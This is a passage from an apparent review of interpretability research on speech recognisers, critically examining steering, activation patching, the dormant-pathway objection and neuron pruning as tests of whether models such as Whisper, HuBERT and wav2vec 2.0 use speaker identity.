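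They then computed steering directions, either by subtracting the source group's average vector from the target group's or from the weights of a probe that separates the two groups. They added the direction to every frame at one layer, only for speakers in the source group, and let the recogniser finish its transcript. After trying many combinations of model, layer, direction and strength, they chose 22 to run again, four of which are in the table. The second column gives the share of source-group clips that a probe assigned to the target group at the first layer checked after steering.

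| Recogniser and push | Assigned to target group | Word error rate before | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male to female | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.8% | −0.24 |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.6% | −0.44 |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English accent | 2.8% → 47.2% | 12.0% | −0.68 |
| wav2vec 2.0, male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.8% | +0.12 |

The push that moved the probe least gave the largest improvement, closing about 8% of the gap in error rate between the Spanish and English speakers. The test had only 36 Spanish speakers, and every speaker read the same 69-word passage, so the improvement amounts to 17 fewer errors (280 instead of 297). The error rate fell in 18 of the 22 reruns, but the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely below zero in only nine, and no reduction reached 0.7 percentage points.

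Bourrel and colleagues chose most of the settings because they had looked promising, so even these figures probably overstate the improvements. They also did not systematically compare the results with those from random directions of the same length, so any small shift might have produced some of the improvements.

The table shows similar results for the two pushes from male to female, but their effects differed in later layers. In wav2vec 2.0, the effect had faded by the last layer, where the probe classified 39.7% of the clips as "female" without the push and 40.6% with it. Later layers may have recovered the speaker's sex from information the push didn't change, as they did after Krishnan and colleagues erased gender. The tiny rise in word errors could easily be due to chance.

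In Whisper, the push lasted to the end of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the audio. There the probe still assigned 96.5% of the men's clips to "female", compared with 5.1% before the push. Errors fell slightly, whereas they should have risen considerably if Whisper relied on this direction to adjust for men's longer vocal tracts. This is fairly good evidence that Whisper makes little use of the direction, although it could still use pitch, formants or other traces of the speaker's sex.

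Changing a linear probe's output is an easy test to pass, because a weighted sum only has to cross a threshold. Bourrel and colleagues also derived the direction for both of these pushes from a probe. Their formula divides each probe weight by the standard deviation of its dimension, which favours dimensions that vary little. A short push along these dimensions can move nearly every clip across the threshold while changing little that a later layer depends on.

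Another problem is that the group averages include padding, because Bourrel and colleagues padded short recordings to 30 seconds and averaged all the frames. For a ten-second clip, two-thirds of the average would come from padding. If Spanish speakers read the passage more slowly than English speakers, their averages contain less padding, and the "accent" direction partly reflects the length of the recording.

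Probe accuracy also did not reliably predict which layers were best for steering. For sex in Whisper, with the group-average direction, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its best steering result was 0.004. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

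*SALSA* (2026), a steering method for speech language models, argues that group averages suit speech tasks poorly and instead trains the steering vector directly to improve performance on the task. That may well produce better transcripts, but the vector need not have anything to do with the speaker, so its success would provide little evidence about whether the model uses speaker information.

In text models, too, a signal that a probe can detect may not be usable for steering. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found that a probe could partly detect one kind of reasoning failure in medical questions, but none of 29 steering settings corrected it.

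### How patching works

Steering adds a vector that the researcher has calculated, whereas patching uses activity the model has produced. The researcher runs the model on a donor recording and saves the activity of one component, such as a layer or an attention head. She then runs the model on a second recording, the recipient, but replaces that component's activity with the saved activity and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If the output changes, the component carries something that the output depends on.

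Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, applied this to Whisper-large-v3 and to Qwen2-Audio, with the option of mixing the two activities instead of replacing one completely:

*ã* = (1 − *α*)*a*(recipient) + *α* *a*(donor).

One experiment used 102 recordings on which Whisper tended to repeat itself endlessly, and patched in activity from clean recordings without repetition. Patching the decoder's cross-attention, which connects the text being written to the audio, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases at layer 23 and in another 13% at layer 18. Patching self-attention or feed-forward layers had no measurable effect. This is a useful control because it shows that repetition does not stop just because some of the model's activity was replaced.

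Their other main experiment is harder to interpret. Whisper sometimes wrote a likely phrase such as "white rice" when the speaker had said "white lice". Glazer and colleagues restored the spoken word in 136 of 153 such cases by patching in activity from white noise. Encoder patches worked in 130 cases and decoder patches in 126, so most errors could be fixed in either place. White noise contains no evidence for "lice", so the patches must have worked by disrupting whatever favoured "rice". They tried patches across all the components, which gave them many chances to correct each error, and they do not report how often the same patches damaged correct transcripts.

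Glazer and colleagues also compared a linear probe on Qwen2-Audio's encoder with the model's own answers. The probe identified the speaker's sex with 94.6% accuracy, while the model's answers were correct 87.8% of the time. They take this to mean that the model has more information than its answers show. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples of the same kind of recording, and the model had to answer without them. They did not patch the information about the speaker's sex, so the experiment does not show what the model does with it.

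### Patching prosody in audio-language models

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, combine probing and patching in a way that would suit speaker identity, but they studied prosody in four audio-language models, which pass speech through an audio encoder into a large language model. They looked at whether a sentence was a question or a statement, and which emotion the speaker expressed.

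One study measured how much prosody affects a model's answer by giving the model the plain transcript, the transcript with a written note such as "(asking a question)", or the audio. A model gains nothing from the voice if it does no better with the audio than with the plain transcript, and it gains as much as the note provides if it does equally well with either. For questions and statements, audio brought three of the models 30% to 36% of the way from their plain-transcript score to their score with the note. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, gained nothing from the audio because it answered "statement" every time.

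But the correct answer was readable inside all four. At each layer, Peng and Nuchged took the vector from which the model produces its answer and applied the model's output weights to it. At a late layer of DeSTA2.5-Audio, the scores for "question" and "statement" ranked the questions above most of the statements. They found that models underused such information in seven of the eleven combinations of model and dataset they could test fairly.

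For patching, they paired recordings by the same speaker, with the same or nearly the same words but opposite prosody. At one late layer, they replaced the answer vector from one recording with the vector from the other, the donor. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a happy donor raised the log-odds of answering "happy" over "sad" by 3.23, and a sad donor lowered them by 3.17. Every such patch, in every model, moved the answer in the predicted direction. Because each pair was matched for speaker and wording, neither can explain the shift.

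Two controls used the same pairs. Replacing the answer vector at layer 1 had almost no effect. Replacing the vectors at every position in the late layer gave inconsistent results, and in one model both question and statement donors pushed the answer towards "question". The layer 1 control is weak because little information from the audio can have reached the answer vector by then. Patching in a donor with the same prosody but different words at the late layer would better test whether only prosody matters.

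The main result is also less surprising because the patched layer was so late. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Peng and Nuchged patched layer 26 of 28, where the answer was easiest to read with the model's own output weights. A vector that already favours "happy" under those weights will make the model more likely to answer "happy". The patch shows that the late signal affects the output, but not how the model derives that signal from the sound.

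They also steered the answer vector along the difference between the two class averages. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this raised the share of angry recordings classified as angry from 37% to 100%. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that strong steering also changed the answer for some recordings of the other class, so it biased the model towards one answer without making it better at telling the two apart. Some of the underuse could be a similar bias. A model can give angry recordings higher "angry" scores than neutral ones and still always answer "neutral" if all the scores fall below the threshold.

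### The dormant-pathway objection

A patch can produce the expected answer in a way that the model never uses by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised this about patches that replace only one direction *v* of a vector. Such a patch adds

(*p*(donor) − *p*(recipient))*v*,

where *p* is the vector's coordinate along *v*. For this to change the output, the coordinate must differ between donor and recipient, and later layers must respond to movement along *v*. The trouble is that these two properties can come from two unrelated parts of *v*.

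The smallest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second unit, which they call dormant, is connected to the output but is always zero, so only the third unit carries the input through to the output.

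Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally produces (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output exactly. However, the patch did not change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The difference in the disconnected first unit activated the dormant second unit instead.

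In a speech model, the first unit could carry a trace of the speaker's voice that no later layer depends on. A patch might then change the transcript through a direction that never varies in ordinary speech, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the recogniser uses that trace.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences with a name. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives some milk to someone. The right answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. Using gradient descent, the researchers searched one feed-forward layer for a direction that, when patched, would make the model prefer the wrong name. The best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, and patching the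 entire layer slightly increased the preference for the right name. A direction in the main vector that passes from layer to layer reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After the same removal, it still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

This suggests that care is needed with the feed-forward layers of speech models. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, these layers expand each vector to 3,072 numbers and then compress it to 768, as GPT-2's do. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions. Most speaker studies instead use the vectors that pass between layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely.

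### Replies, and a test with planted pathways

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they apply it to the third unit, which carries the signal. After they remove the part of this direction that the output weights map to zero, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction would be wrongly classified as an illusion.

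That number depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If the patch replaces the whole coordinate along the remaining part, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction then also gives 5, so neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles.

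Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patches in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this is the wrong measure, because several components usually contribute to one answer. A component that shifts half of the model's preference therefore matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

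More generally, an altered vector may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural vectors are those within a circle of radius 1. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Similarly, a patch that gave a child's pitch to a voice with a large man's formants would produce a combination that may be absent from the model's training data.

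Pushing activations outside their natural range is not always harmful. Grant and colleagues distinguish changes that have no effect on later layers from changes that activate hidden pathways, and stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Which pathway is active matters a great deal if the claim is that a recogniser normally uses the speaker's voice, but not if the claim is only that a synthesiser can raise the pitch.

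Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect the problem. In four text models, they planted hidden pathways designed to stay inactive on every test sentence but switch on when an intervention pushed the vectors outside their usual range. They then turned the pathways off to identify exactly which interventions had depended on them.

They trained a direction to produce the desired answer in a task on "he" and "she". When the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the direction's successes relied mainly on those pathways. Checking whether the patched vector looked natural did not help, because on this task the vectors that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural vectors than the ones that succeeded genuinely.

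A better test was to keep every later unit within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and check whether the effect remained. The test worked well when individual units went outside their normal range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of units was unusual.

Planted pathways show that interventions can go wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen found that about 30% did for one grammatical task, when they searched for a direction while excluding the ones most likely to be genuine. The risk therefore seems greatest for directions optimised to change the output, and smaller for patches that use whole natural vectors.

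The objection also applies mainly to positive results, because a dormant pathway can make a model appear to use speaker information when it does not. Such a pathway is less likely to explain why Whisper's word errors barely changed when its internal representations were steered from male to female.

### Patching the speaker

No one appears to have published an experiment that patches speaker identity inside wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM. The nearest work, *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models* (Cox and Barker, 2026), changes the voice in the input instead of in the activations. Cox and Barker used a speech synthesiser to make 32 voices each read the same 256 texts. They kept each of the three models frozen and averaged its last-layer output over each utterance. They then trained a small network on these averages to place recordings of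 the same voice close together in one half of its output and recordings of the same text close together in the other half.

On VoxCeleb, the speaker half gave an equal error rate of 24.7% for WavLM, compared with 38.7% for the original averages and 42.5% for the text half. The separation was incomplete, since a classifier could still recognise spoken keywords from the speaker half with 84.9% accuracy. These results concern what outside networks can extract, and WavLM's own computation was unchanged.

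Synthetic recordings of this kind are exactly what a patching experiment needs, because they vary the voice and keep the words. A researcher could take a frame *x* from Ann's recording and replace Ann's voice with Ben's:

*x*′ = *x* + *P*(*b* − *a*),

where *a* and *b* are the two speakers' average vectors and *P* keeps only the part in the speaker subspace. Using averages avoids having to match frames, which would be awkward because Ann and Ben take different amounts of time over each sound. The patched vectors would then go through the rest of a speech recogniser.

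Patching usually works best when the donor and recipient have different correct answers, such as "happy" and "sad". Here the correct transcript is the same for both voices, so the patch could only add errors, as many other kinds of damage would. Ambiguous vowels would give a sharper test. Speakers' vowels overlap, so the same sound may be "bit" from one person and "bet" from another. If the recogniser uses the voice to decide between them, changing only the speaker part of the vectors should shift its output from one word to the other in a predictable direction.

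The experiment would need three controls. The first would give the model its own activity back, as *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) does when patching demographic identity in a text model. If the output changes at all, there is a mistake in the code. The second would take the donor average from another of Ann's recordings, and the third would shift the activity by the same distance in a random direction. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the largest effect should also correct for the number of layers tried, as *Readable, Faithful, Used* does for its 32 layers.

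If "bit" did not become "bet", the result would be harder to interpret, because later layers might have recovered Ann's voice from information outside the speaker subspace, just as recognisers recovered gender after erasure. Repeating the patch at every layer would make such recovery less likely.

### Pruning neurons that respond to speakers

Pruning permanently removes part of a network. In *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pruned the feed-forward layers because earlier work had found that compressing them especially harmed performance on speaker tasks. Each of these layers in wav2vec 2.0 Base has 3,072 hidden neurons. Ordinary pruning removes the neurons with the smallest weights. Lin and colleagues instead kept those that seemed to respond to particular voices or sounds, and tested whether this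 preserved speaker identification.

They chose the neurons without labels. They sorted frames into three clusters, which turned out to roughly separate vowels from consonants, and recordings into two clusters by their i-vectors, an older kind of speaker summary that also needs no labels. A neuron counted as active in a frame if its value was among the top 1%. They selected neurons that were active in more than 1% of the frames of one cluster but not of the others. A voice neuron also had to pass this threshold in all three frame clusters.

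One of the two voice clusters was 97% male and the other was 90% female. The selected neurons therefore respond to differences between groups of voices and may do little to distinguish one woman from another.

Lin and colleagues pruned wav2vec 2.0 in one step, leaving an average of 780 neurons per layer. They then froze the pruned model and trained new classifiers on it for four tasks from the SUPERB benchmark.

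| Neurons kept | Speaker accuracy | Phoneme error rate | Emotion accuracy | Intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.2% | 5.7% | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Largest weights | 63.4% | 11.2% | 60.8% | 91.0% |
| Selected for voices and sounds | 70.7% | 11.3% | 62.9% | 95.7% |

Ordinary pruning lowered speaker identification accuracy by 11.8 points, and keeping the selected neurons recovered 7.3 of them. Keeping them did not improve phoneme recognition, but it raised accuracy at recognising a speaker's intent by 4.6 points over ordinary pruning, so the benefit was not limited to speaker tasks. The benefit was smaller when Lin and colleagues pruned gradually down to 512 neurons, with further pretraining after each step. Protecting the selected neurons then raised speaker accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.3%.

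A further test used gradual pruning on MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes spectrograms as input. Speaker accuracy was 51.0% with ordinary pruning. Protecting both the voice neurons and the sound neurons raised it to 52.7%, but protecting only the sound neurons lowered it to 49.9%, and protecting only the voice neurons lowered it to 48.8%. These differences are small, and they do not suggest that a separate set of neurons stores speaker identity.

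Lin and colleagues trained a new classifier after each pruning, so their results show how well speaker identity can still be decoded from the pruned model, but not whether the model itself depends on the voice neurons. To test that, one could reverse the procedure by removing only the voice neurons and measuring, without retraining, how much worse the model predicts hidden frames. This could be compared with the effect of removing the same number of other neurons with similar activity and weight sizes. Running the same test on a fine-tuned recogniser and measuring word errors would show whether transcription depends on the voice neurons.
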